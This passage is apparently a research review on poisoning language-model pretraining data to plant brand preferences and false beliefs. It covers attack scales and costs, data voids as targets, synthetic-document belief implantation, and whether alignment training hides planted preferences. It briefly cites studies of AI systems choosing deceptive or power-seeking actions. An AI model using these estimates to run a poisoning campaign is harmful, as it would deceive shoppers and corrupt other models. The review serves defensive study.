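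The figures are consistent, since one million is 0.001% of 100 billion. But they come from a single corpus size, so they fit a rule of "0.001%" as well as a rule of "one million tokens" and cannot separate the two hypotheses. The 4.8 percent increase is modest, whether it is in percentage points or proportional. NYU Langone, the New York medical centre behind the study, describes the result as a significantly greater risk of medical harm. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, concludes that even a small amount of misinformation can produce harmful models.

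The study adds a case in which the planted text consisted of articles rather than answers to questions, had no trigger, and covered a subject already widely discussed on the web. In Graf and colleagues' models, a million tokens of repeated praise moved the preference score by about 15 points. The two measures differ too much to compare directly, but one would expect a smaller effect when there is so much opposing text.

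### What this would mean for ten trillion tokens

A corpus of ten trillion tokens would be nearly twice the size of Olmo 3's. The table extends two results from Graf and colleagues' largest base model to that scale. The first column gives estimates if the effect depends on the number of planted texts, and the second if it depends on their share of the corpus.

| Rise in preference score | Planted tokens at 1.3B weights | Needed if the count decides | Needed if the rate decides |
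|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 points | 520,000 | 520,000 (about 10,000 short texts) | 100 million (2 million texts) |
| 18.7 points | 5.2 million | 5.2 million (about 100,000 texts) | 1 billion (20 million texts) |

A small marketing agency could write 10,000 short texts in an afternoon with a language model, but 20 million is closer to the output of a large spam operation. Both columns count only text that ends up in the corpus. An attacker would have to publish far more, because crawlers and filters miss or discard most of what is published.

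The two estimates differ by a factor of almost 200 because the imagined corpus is almost 200 times larger than the largest one Graf and colleagues used. Their own corpora differ in size only by a factor of 20. Souly and colleagues used up to 260 billion tokens, which is still nearly 40 times less than the imagined corpus, and they tested a trigger instead of an opinion. The estimate based on a count fits the small models better, but a dilution effect too slight to notice over a 20-fold range could become large over another 200-fold one.

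Commercial developers also now tend to use more text per weight than these experiments did. At 40 tokens per weight, a corpus of ten trillion tokens would go with a model of 250 billion weights, but developers often train much smaller models on that much text. The smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion weights, was trained on about 850 tokens per weight. If larger models offset dilution by learning faster, a small model trained on an enormous corpus would lack that offset. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean text for a given model size only fourfold.

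Even where a smooth curve fits the small models well, its slope may change with scale. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poisoned text raised a model's perplexity on clean text. The relative increase $\Delta$ roughly followed a power law in the poison rate $\varepsilon$:

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}.$$

The exponent $a$ drifted as training went on and was higher in larger models. Small changes in $a$ make a large difference when extrapolating across a wide range of rates. Cutting the rate a hundredfold leaves a tenth of the damage if $a$ is 0.5, but a hundredth if $a$ is 1. Halder and colleagues studied a general loss of quality, at higher rates than most attacks use, so their exponents don't apply directly to brand preferences. But a curve for preferences fitted to models with at most 1.3 billion weights could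 likewise be wrong for larger models.

A more direct test would keep the model at 1.3 billion weights and the planted text at 500,000 tokens, and increase only the clean text, from 50 billion tokens to a trillion or more. If the preference persisted, the estimate of 10,000 short texts would be worth taking seriously. The clean text would need to include plenty of ordinary writing about both brands, since a real campaign would have to compete with it.

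## How do prior knowledge and competing text change the result?

Planted text should move a model's answers further on an obscure product than on a famous one, because there is less competing text. The tally of printer comparisons shows how large the gap could be. Suppose a company plants 200 statements that its product is better than a rival's. The training corpus might already contain 50 comparisons of the two products if both are obscure, or 500,000 if both are famous. The table gives the share of comparisons that favour the company after the planting, and the number of planted statements needed to raise that share to 90%.

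| Existing comparisons | Favouring the company before | After 200 planted statements | Planted statements needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, evenly split | 50% | 90% | 200 |
| 50, all for the rival | 0% | 80% | 450 |
| 500,000, evenly split | 50% | 50.02% | 2 million |
| 500,000, all for the rival | 0% | 0.04% | 4.5 million |

The famous product needs 10,000 times as much planted text because people have already written 10,000 times as much about it. A larger corpus usually contains more about HP and Epson, but perhaps still nothing about a printer that went on sale last month.

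A tally treats every statement as equal and permanent. Experiments on how models learn facts contradict both assumptions.

### Data voids

A data void is a subject with so little reliable text that a small amount of new text dominates. Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in May 2018 for search queries that turn up few or no results. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page consisted mostly of entries that weather and property sites generate automatically for every town. New pages about the town, with a little search engine optimization, could easily have reached that first page.

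Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* describes how new brands were already doing something similar by looking for a web address and a search term that nobody else was using. A company that invents a name for its product creates a data void and is the first to fill it, without needing fake accounts. When a crawler arrives, the company's own press releases and product pages may be the only text about the product, leaving no competing text in the model's training data.

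Famous subjects have data voids too, such as how Citroen and Renault compare on rough roads. An attacker may also find it easier to saturate the web text of a language in which people publish little, as Graf and colleagues point out.

Golebiewski and boyd recommend making sure that good material exists on vulnerable subjects, because deleting bad pages leaves the void open to new ones. A good new page can improve search results as soon as a search engine indexes it, but it can influence a model's training only if it is on the web before the crawl.

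### Learning and forgetting rare facts

A planted claim faces little competing text in a data void, but the model still has to learn it, and models are bad at learning facts that they rarely encounter. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents relevant to individual trivia questions, such as those that mention both Dante and Florence for a question about the city where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. These counts are rough, because only about 60% of a sample of 300 documents that the researchers checked by hand contained anything useful for answering the question.

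Kandpal and colleagues found that people given the background text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions are not inherently harder. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped significantly on questions that had many relevant documents in the original data, but changed little on those that had few, because the first model had hardly learned those answers either.

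*RPDR* (2026), which proposes a way to answer questions about rare subjects, still starts from the problem that Kandpal and colleagues described, although language models have improved a great deal since BLOOM. Citing a later study, it adds that models tend to mix up rare facts with more popular ones. This could hurt a newcomer, because a model that has learned only a little about an obscure printer may fill the gaps with what it has learned about HP's.

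Kandpal and colleagues also compared five separately built corpora and found that questions with many relevant documents in one tended to have many in the others (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97). A subject with little coverage in a public corpus therefore probably has little in a commercial developer's corpus too. Anyone can search the public corpora for data voids, which would help an attacker choose a target.

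In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how a model learns single facts. They resumed pretraining on partly trained copies of OLMo and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages were repeated word for word ten times, 100 training steps apart. Others appeared ten times with different wording, or only once. After each training step, the researchers measured the log-probability the model gave to a key phrase from the passage.

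The log-probability jumped after each insertion and then sank again while the model trained on other text. Chang and colleagues describe how much of the gain survives with the ratio

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell_t - \ell_0}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_0},$$

where $\ell_0$ is the log-probability before the first insertion, $\ell_{\text{peak}}$ the highest value soon after the last one, and $\ell_t$ the value $t$ steps after that. If the log-probability rises from −8 to −6 and later falls back to −7, half of the gain remains. The loss followed a power law, fast at first and then slower.

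The model forgot these invented facts even though nothing in the corpus contradicted them. So a model can forget a claim even in a complete data void if the claim appears too rarely in training, which is how Chang and colleagues explain the poor results on rare facts.

Forgetting also affects whether the outcome depends on the poison rate or the poison count. If an attacker plants a fixed number of texts, they are further apart in a larger corpus, and the model forgets more between them. The rate would then matter even without competing text. However, the model with 7 billion weights gained more from each insertion than the one with 1 billion, and training on larger batches of text slowed the forgetting. Developers who use larger corpora usually also use larger models and batches, which could offset the extra forgetting between planted texts.

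A simple tally also doesn't account for repetition. Identical copies raised the log-probability more than paraphrases did, but the gain faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two had about the same effect. By this measure, an attacker gains little from rewording a text, apart from getting it past programs that remove duplicates.

### Consistent and scattered claims

No competing text contradicted the facts that Chang and colleagues invented. To study the effect of contradictions within a corpus, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on maths problems that came with both right and wrong solutions. In some corpora, all the wrong solutions followed the same false rule. In nearly all versions of this test, the models showed no preference for the right solutions when right and wrong ones were equally common. They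 favoured the wrong answer in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions were wrong, and in 90% when 80% were wrong.

Errors that differed from one another had less influence than their number would suggest. When each problem had one right solution and four different wrong ones, a model with 86 million parameters gave the right answer a probability of 36%, rather than the 20% expected from counting the solutions.

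A promotional campaign looks more like the consistent rule, since every planted text reaches the same conclusion. Genuine customers disagree, and those who prefer the rival do so for different reasons. If opinions about brands behave like Krestnikov's maths problems, a coordinated campaign would have more influence than the same amount of mixed comment. The comparison is loose, because a model can partly learn to compute the single right answer to a maths problem, and opinions about car seats have no such answer. Krestnikov also trained models on equal amounts of true Wikipedia text and text in which a program had replaced names consistently, so that France always became Japan. These models showed no preference for the true version either.

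### False beliefs in a finished model

What a model has already learned affects how easily further training can instill a new claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this with synthetic document fine-tuning. In this method, one language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents as if a false claim were true, and researchers train a finished assistant on them. For each of 24 false claims, Slocum and colleagues trained a separate copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The documents for one claim totaled about 20 million tokens and cost around $80 to generate.

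A model can repeat a claim without using it for anything else, so the researchers measured what they call belief depth. They tested whether a model applies the claim in tasks that never mention it, whether it sticks to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activations for the claim resemble those for true statements. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). To test belief in this claim, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly the ovens wear out.

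The results varied with how plausible each claim was to begin with.

| Kind of claim | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Took hold; activations looked like those for true statements |
| Event within the period covered | Golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Took hold; three of five claims looked like true statements |
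| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly took hold and survived challenge, but activations differed from those for true statements |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Affected some answers but often gave way under challenge |

To find these differences in activations, the researchers trained a simple classifier to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. It failed on the most plausible falsehoods. The probability that the model assigned to each false claim before fine-tuning also predicted fairly well how successfully it could be implanted, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most measures. By this standard, a claim that one printer uses less ink than another would probably be easier to implant than a claim that a printer needs no ink. However, Slocum and colleagues tested only factual claims, and they name value judgments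 as a subject for further work.

Once a model had adopted a false belief, the belief was hard to correct. When the researchers told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, it abandoned the claim only slightly more often. In four-turn debates with a second model that pointed out contradictions, the trained models usually kept their position and often gave counterarguments. Longer reasoning also did little to correct the beliefs. One reasoning transcript cited 350°F as the common advice but still concluded that 450°F was right.

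However, a model's answer could depend on how the question is worded. The model trained on the gravity claim used an inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. A single test question can therefore be misleading about what a model has learned.

Slocum and colleagues got about the same results whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the effect on some tests. Obvious signs of machine writing, such as a leftover "[Name Here]", mattered much less than whether the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with one another. The researchers also report that the method still works on models that know about it. An attacker might therefore succeed with text that any human reader would recognize as fake, if it gets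 through the developer's filters.

Planting the claim in many kinds of documents made little difference when the researchers asked the model about it directly, but it made the model much better at using the claim in indirect tasks. This would matter to marketers because shoppers seldom ask a question that matches the planted text.

Models usually adopted the claims after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. These figures do not apply directly to pretraining, because fine-tuning gave the planted text several advantages. It made up half of the documents, it came at the end of training, and nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicted it. Planted text usually has none of these advantages in pretraining. On the other hand, fine-tuning has to overcome what a model has already learned, whereas a model may be trained on text planted in its pretraining corpus before it has learned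 anything about the subject.

Fine-tuning on a single subject also has side effects. Slocum and colleagues' models brought up the implanted subject more often than the original model did, even in answers to loosely related questions. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, gave models a list of real and invented names and asked which were real. Models fine-tuned on synthetic documents asserting one false claim did worse than the original model, although their general benchmark scores stayed about the same. A model that learned the claim in pretraining, among trillions of other tokens, might show neither problem, and its developer would have less reason to suspect anything.

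### Famous brands and newcomers

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash) to recommend a skincare product from lists of ten, using prompts in English or Chinese. In each list, one product was from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and nine were from invented brands. All ten had the same price, rating, number of reviews and description. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. A model with no preference would recommend it about 10% of the time.

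The models' preference for real brands mostly disappeared when the invented brand had an advantage. Chu and Hou estimate that, when choosing between two products, models would pick an invented brand half the time if its rating were 0.075 stars higher or its price about 7% lower. When the invented brand had clearly better specifications, the models chose the real one in less than 5% of trials. Results varied widely between models. With the smallest rating advantage tested, GPT-4o-mini chose the invented brand 92% of the time, Gemini 83% and Claude 22%.

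Chu and Hou changed the prompts but not the models' training, so their study cannot show what kind of text produced the preference. The real brands had appeared on web pages for years, in praise, complaints and plain mentions, while the invented names were chosen because web searches did not find them and the models did not recognize them. Chu and Hou conclude that the models default to a familiar name when they have no other information to base a choice on.

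If so, a newcomer could try to make its name familiar to a model rather than convince the model that its product is the best. Familiarity might be enough for the model to choose it over otherwise equal unknown brands, though nobody has tested how much text that would take. If the assistant looks up prices and ratings, the newcomer may not need to influence training at all, since a small advantage in either can outweigh a competitor's famous name.

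Turning a model against an established brand is harder. A few hundred hostile statements about CeraVe would be a tiny fraction of what people have written about it, and judging by numbers alone, they would change almost nothing. A narrow claim, such as that one of its creams reacts badly with a particular medicine, would face much less competing text because few pages discuss the question. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that a plausible claim of this kind is also the easiest to implant.

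Rival campaigns can cancel one another out, at least when the text is in the prompt. Chu and Hou added scientific-sounding claims, including made-up trial results, to the descriptions of invented brands. When one invented brand had such claims, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20%. With three it was 55%, and with all nine it was 94%, because the claims no longer set any brand apart. Campaigns in pretraining data might also become less effective once competitors copy them, but a model trained on such text would be familiar with the new names, so the result could be different.

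### The missing experiment

No published pretraining experiment seems to have varied the amounts of both planted and opposing text about the same products. Graf and colleagues promoted one side of three well-known pairs, but didn't count or change the existing text about them in the corpus. They also report averages across the pairs, so readers can't tell whether the results differed between pairs that people often compare and pairs that they seldom do. Krestnikov varied the amount of text on both sides, but for maths problems. Churina and colleagues varied the share of false passages, but in models that had already finished pretraining.

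A direct test could use pairs of invented brands, so that the researchers control every mention of them. For each pair, they would plant zero to 20,000 texts favouring each brand, choosing the two numbers independently, and spread the texts evenly through a corpus of ordinary web text. If only the ratio matters, 200 texts against 50 should produce the same preference as 20,000 against 5,000. If forgetting matters too, the smaller set should produce a weaker preference or none.

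This need not take much computing. One model could learn about hundreds of pairs at once, each with different amounts of text, as Zhang and colleagues' models did with a hundred. Graf and colleagues trained their largest model in about nine hours on four server nodes with Nvidia H100 chips. Some invented names will sound better than others, so the researchers would have to train several models and change which pairs get which amounts of text. They should also train some models on a single pair, to check whether planting many pairs together makes each preference easier to learn.

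Invented brands have no history, so a second set of pairs should consist of real products, from obscure to famous. Researchers could count the existing documents about each product with Kandpal and colleagues' method, then plant the same amount of text for each. They should also vary the amount of text that mentions a brand without judging it, such as manuals and delivery notices. The tally ignores such text, but if frequent mentions alone can lead a model to recommend a brand, these mentions may protect an established brand as well as praise does.

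## Does alignment training remove the preference or hide it?

Alignment training can remove most of a planted preference, at least as measured by comparing two fixed answers. In the largest model that Graf and colleagues poisoned, the preference for the promoted brand was 19.0 points above a clean model's before SFT and 2.6 points above it afterwards. Zhang and colleagues still found a preference after both SFT and DPO, in models more than five times as large. Neither team tested whether training removed the missing part of the preference from the weights or only stopped it from showing in the answers.

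### Erased, hidden or open

Suppose a base model has learned from planted text to prefer HP printers to Epson's. Alignment training could erase the preference, leaving the model as if it had never been trained on the planted text. It could also hide the preference, so that the assistant says both brands have their merits even though its weights still lean towards HP. Or the assistant could still openly recommend HP.

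Whether alignment training removes the preference or hides it matters to a company that trains the model further on its own data, because a hidden preference might come back. It also matters when a user rejects an even-handed reply and asks the model to name one product. It makes no difference to a shopper who accepts the even-handed reply.

Four tests could tell the outcomes apart. In each, the comparison is with a clean model that has had the same alignment training.

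| Test | Erased | Hidden | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answers to shopping questions | Same as clean model | Same as clean model | Recommends HP more often |
| Forced choice between two answers | Same as clean model | Usually still favours HP | Favours HP |
| Probe of internal activations | Same as clean model | Differs | Differs |
| Brief retraining | Learns to favour HP no faster than clean model | Preference returns quickly | Preference is already there |

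The forced-choice test can miss a hidden preference that appears only in some settings, such as text that looks like a forum page. Probing is also harder for opinions than for facts. Slocum and colleagues trained their classifier to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, but there are no "true" brand preferences to train one on.

Retraining needs a control, since any model will learn to praise HP if it sees enough praise. Researchers would train the poisoned and clean assistants on the same few pro-HP answers and compare how fast each one changes. A stronger test could train both on ordinary text that mentions neither brand. If only the poisoned model started to favour HP again, alignment training must have hidden the preference rather than removed it.

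Graf and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used only the forced choice to measure preferences.

### What was left after supervised fine-tuning

Graf and colleagues fine-tuned all their models for two epochs on the chat and safety parts of Dolci, the SFT dataset for Olmo 3, and added no planted text at this stage. The table gives the rise in preference score over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points. "Labelled" text marks the speakers as user and assistant, "Q/A" text marks only the question and answer, and "unlabelled" text has no markers.

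| Weights | Before SFT: labelled, 0.1% | After SFT: labelled, 0.001% | After SFT: labelled, 0.01% | After SFT: labelled, 0.1% | After SFT: Q/A, 0.1% | After SFT: unlabelled, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| 150M | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| 260M | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 709M | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 1.3B | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.2 | −0.3 |

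At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. A fall of 16 points or more is too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the small rises that remain in the larger models.

Each score is based on only 60 test questions, so one question is worth about 1.7 points. If a clean and a poisoned model give different answers on 12 of them, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 6 points. The printed scores are not multiples of 1.7, so they may also be averaged over several splits of the questions into planted and test sets. Graf and colleagues report no repeated runs.

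SFT also moved the scores of the clean models, which were trained without planted text, by 1.2 to 1.9 points. The score rose in the four smaller models, by 1.5 points on average, and fell by 1.2 in the largest. If the largest clean model's score had also risen by 1.5 points, the poisoned models of that size would have differed from it by −0.4, +0.6 and 0.0 points at the three poison rates. Chance variation in the clean baseline could therefore explain the whole apparent remaining effect at 1.3 billion weights with labelled text.

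SFT also nearly removed the effect of the poison rate in the largest model. A hundredfold increase in the rate added almost 8 points to the shift before SFT but changed it by only 0.3 points afterwards. In the smallest model, the shift after SFT still grew with the rate, from 1.8 to 7.4 points, and was similar in all three formats, so some of the preference probably survived there.

Graf and colleagues conclude that unlabelled text is less effective after SFT. That holds for their two largest models, but the gap in the 1.3-billion-weight model is 2.9 points, or less than two questions. In the two smallest models, unlabelled text left the largest shift of the three formats. A company that plants ordinary prose can't count on the preference surviving, but these figures don't show that planting dialogues would work better.

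The test also changed between the two stages. Graf and colleagues asked each base model questions in the format of its planted text, but asked the fine-tuned models the same questions in the chat format used for SFT. Some of the fall may therefore come from the change of format rather than a loss of the preference. Asking the fine-tuned models the questions in the original format would be an easy way to check. A high score would mean that the preference was hidden and tied to text that looks like the planted pages.

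### Why the two experiments differ

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues count any measurable effect as persistence, and with 500 product questions they could detect a smaller effect than Graf and colleagues could with 60. For example, a 4-point shift that survived alignment training might have counted as persistence in the first study but been indistinguishable from noise in the second. But the studies also differed in ways that could have produced a real gap in persistence. Model size alone is not enough to explain such a gap, since Zhang and colleagues' two smallest models, with 604 million and 1 billion weights, are in the same size range as Graf and colleagues' two largest.

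One possible explanation is the chat format of the planted text. Zhang and colleagues used real chat templates, which resemble a finished chatbot's format more than plain speaker labels do, so a preference learned from them might carry over more easily. Graf and colleagues tested three simpler formats and found no consistent advantage for the more chat-like ones. Hu and colleagues planted a triggered behaviour instead of an opinion, and it survived alignment far better when the planted text stated the rule in prose than when it gave chat-style examples. Nobody has compared real chat templates with plain text for a brand preference.

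The fine-tuning data differed too, and neither team varied its amount or content. Graf and colleagues gave all five of their models the same SFT data, but the smallest had only a twentieth as much pretraining text as the largest. SFT was therefore a far bigger share of the smallest model's training, yet that model kept more of its planted preference than any other. This doesn't fit a simple account in which a larger share of SFT removes more of the preference.

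The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, might explain that pattern. Graf and colleagues used one SFT learning rate for all five sizes, whereas developers usually lower it for larger models. A rate that suits a model with 65 million weights may disturb one with 1.3 billion much more. Running SFT on the largest model at several learning rates would test this.

The two studies also differ in the number of brand pairs. If planting a hundred pairs together taught Zhang and colleagues' models a general habit of picking a winner, that habit could also have helped each preference survive alignment. The amount of text per pair is a less likely cause, because Graf and colleagues' largest model, at the middle rate, was trained on about five times as much text about its single pair. No experiment has varied the number of pairs.

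The length of pretraining also differed. Relative to their size, Zhang and colleagues' smaller models had more training text than Graf and colleagues' models, and their largest had less. Longer training might fix a preference more firmly, or it might give the model more ordinary text that competes with it, but this is also untested.

The test questions may have mattered more. Some of Zhang and colleagues' held-out questions may nearly repeat the planted ones. Graf and colleagues' questions are a harder test of a planted preference, because each is paired with an answer that gives a new reason for preferring the brand and runs to about three sentences instead of one. Scoring the same models on both sets of questions would show how much this matters.

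Finally, counting wins can exaggerate a loss. Let $m$ be the log-probability of the answer favouring the promoted brand minus that of the swapped answer. If $m$ varies from question to question in a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the expected preference score is

$$S = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Graf and colleagues' largest poisoned model scored 71.5% before SFT and 54.0% after it, so $\mu/\sigma$ fell from about 0.57 to 0.10. The average tilt towards the brand may have shrunk, or SFT may have made the answers vary more for other reasons. If the tilt had stayed the same, the spread would have had to grow almost sixfold, so the tilt itself probably weakened. Printing the average differences in log-probability as well as the wins would settle the question.

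### How training without brands can change answers about brands

Alignment training can change what a model writes about Citroen even if the training data never mentions the company. The same weights produce every answer, so training the model to refuse dangerous requests or summarise emails can also alter what it has learned about cars. Small preferences are the easiest to reverse, because a slight change can switch the order of two answers that were almost equally probable.

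SFT also teaches a style of answering. If the example conversations weigh up two programming languages or two holiday destinations, the model may learn to treat all comparisons that way, including those between car makers. It would then give outright recommendations less often in free-form answers, but this would not by itself lower the preference score, because "Citroen is better" and "Renault is better" would both become less probable.

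Context may also play a part. A base model learns that forum pages, advertisements and encyclopedia entries differ in style and in the claims they make. SFT teaches it that replies in the chat format are written by a careful assistant, and the model may draw less on what it learned from promotional comments when it writes such replies. A larger model may separate these contexts more sharply, which would fit Graf and colleagues' results. If this explanation is right, the preference is hidden, but no experiment has tested it for brand preferences.

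The alignment data may also mention the brands. Graf and colleagues kept their planted text out of SFT, but a large collection of chat and safety examples could easily include questions about vaccines. Answers about Pfizer and Moderna would then compete directly with the planted text.

### What preference fine-tuning adds

DPO aims at an ideal result that one can write down. If $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$ after SFT, the ideal model after DPO is

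$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $r$ is the quality score implied by the raters' choices, and $\beta$ sets how closely the new model must stay to the old one. For an answer favouring HP and one favouring Epson, the ratio of probabilities becomes

$$\frac{\pi(y_{\text{HP}} \mid x)}{\pi(y_{\text{Epson}} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_{\text{HP}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_{\text{Epson}} \mid x)}\, e^{(r_{\text{HP}} - r_{\text{Epson}})/\beta}.$$

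If raters prefer neither brand, the last factor is 1 and the ratio doesn't change. Suppose that after SFT the model recommends HP in 6% of its replies and Epson in 2%, and gives a balanced answer in the rest. If raters like balanced answers best, DPO might cut the two recommendations to 0.6% and 0.2%. In this ideal case DPO hides the planted preference without removing any of it, because shoppers would rarely see a recommendation but the model would still favour HP by three to one when forced to choose.

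Actual training only approximates the formula, and it uses pairs about other subjects, whose effects on the preference are hard to predict. DPO made little difference in Hu and colleagues' largest model, where the triggered behaviour appeared on 92.0% of test prompts after SFT and 91.3% after DPO. To remove a brand preference with DPO, a developer would probably have to know about it first and include pairs that mark the slanted recommendation as the worse answer.

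### Other tendencies learned in pretraining

Studies of other attitudes suggest that much of what a model learns in pretraining often survives alignment training. Tice and colleagues added documents about AI conduct to pretraining, then trained their models with SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. When tested with a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given added documents about well-behaved AI systems.

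Tice and colleagues' documents were news articles, stories and papers without chat markers, so this kind of text can have a lasting effect on a model with 6.9 billion weights. They used far more text than Graf and colleagues planted, and tested the model more consistently, with multiple-choice questions both before and after alignment. They had also included such questions in both stages of training.

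The documents about badly behaved systems made the base model slightly worse, but after SFT and DPO that model chose the harmful action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make such conduct easier to target in later training. If brand opinions worked this way, planted attacks on a rival might survive that training less well than planted praise. The parallel is weak, however, because developers train assistants to avoid harmful conduct and have no similar reason to train away a dislike of Renault.

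SFT and DPO didn't improve every model either. The one trained on documents about good conduct got slightly worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the safety data, which covered users' requests for dangerous or toxic material, and the test, which covered deception and power-seeking by the AI system itself. Alignment training may likewise have little effect on a brand preference if none of its examples cover a similar subject. Each result comes from a single pretraining run.

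In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped the fine-tuning datasets of two models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, to separate the influence of pretraining from that of supervised fine-tuning. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data did, which suggests that the biases come more from pretraining. On a measure of how well a grouping fits, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so the groups overlap a lot, but the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

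Itzhak and colleagues distinguish a latent bias, which a model acquires in pretraining, from the observed bias in its answers. Before fine-tuning, OLMo and T5 both scored near zero on a test of whether a model accepts an argument because its conclusion is believable. After fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored +0.50 on valid arguments. When the researchers swapped the two models' fine-tuning data, most versions of each model kept the same sign. Fine-tuning had brought out a difference that did not show in the base models' scores. However, OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, which may account for some of what the study attributes to pretraining.

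The study also shows that a single fine-tuning run can be unreliable. Itzhak and colleagues ran each fine-tuning with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. In some cases, one seed gave a bias score near zero and another gave a much higher one. Repeated runs would make the differences of one to three points that Graf and colleagues found easier to interpret.

Political opinions also seem to persist, though which stage produces them is less clear. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, asked Olmo 3 about 239 policy statements at several points in its training. On eight broad issues, such as migration and social welfare, the base model leaned the same way as the versions after SFT and after DPO. The lean also correlated strongly with the training text (0.91 to 0.96).

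This doesn't prove that the opinions survived from pretraining, because the later data leaned the same way, and more strongly. Ceron and colleagues classified 1.8 times as many documents left-leaning as right-leaning in the main pretraining corpus, 6.3 times as many in the SFT data and 4.5 times as many in the DPO data. SFT could have produced the same opinions by itself. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between models' views on US Supreme Court cases and their post-training data. Planted brand preferences are easier to trace to pretraining, since researchers can make sure the fine-tuning data don't repeat them.

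### Can a hidden preference come back?

Some evidence suggests that alignment training is partly reversible. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned aligned models further in *Language Models Resist Alignment* and found that the models drifted back towards the behaviour they had after pretraining. The aligned behaviour declined quickly at first, then more slowly as the models approached their earlier state. This tendency, which they call elasticity, was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

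Their explanation treats training as compression. A model has a limited number of weights to predict all its training text, and far more of that text comes from pretraining than from alignment. When new training disturbs the weights, the model's fit to the small alignment dataset worsens far more than its fit to the pretraining corpus. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that models with more thorough alignment training start out better behaved but deteriorate faster when someone fine-tunes them on contrary examples. So if a model's preference score is close to a clean model's, that is weak evidence that the preference has been erased.

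Elasticity could reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Graf and colleagues' larger models showed less of the planted preference after SFT, while Ji and colleagues' larger models returned more readily to what they had learned in pretraining. Both could be true if alignment training hides more of the preference in larger models and erases less of it. But Ji and colleagues studied alignment in general, and a narrow preference learned from a tiny part of the corpus may not respond to training in the same way as a model's overall behavior.

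Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning Graf and colleagues' largest poisoned and clean assistants on a few thousand ordinary documents that mention no car makers, and measuring the preference score as they went. This would take much less compute than pretraining new models. If the gap between the two moved back towards 19 points, that would suggest SFT had hidden the preference. If the gap didn't change, they could add a few pro-Citroen answers to the training data and see whether the poisoned assistant learned from them faster than the clean one. If it did not, SFT had probably erased the preference.

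### Long reinforcement learning

Current assistants also go through a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a planted opinion survives this stage. Graf and colleagues stopped after supervised fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues stopped after direct preference optimization. Tice and colleagues list the lack of reinforcement learning as a limitation of their work.

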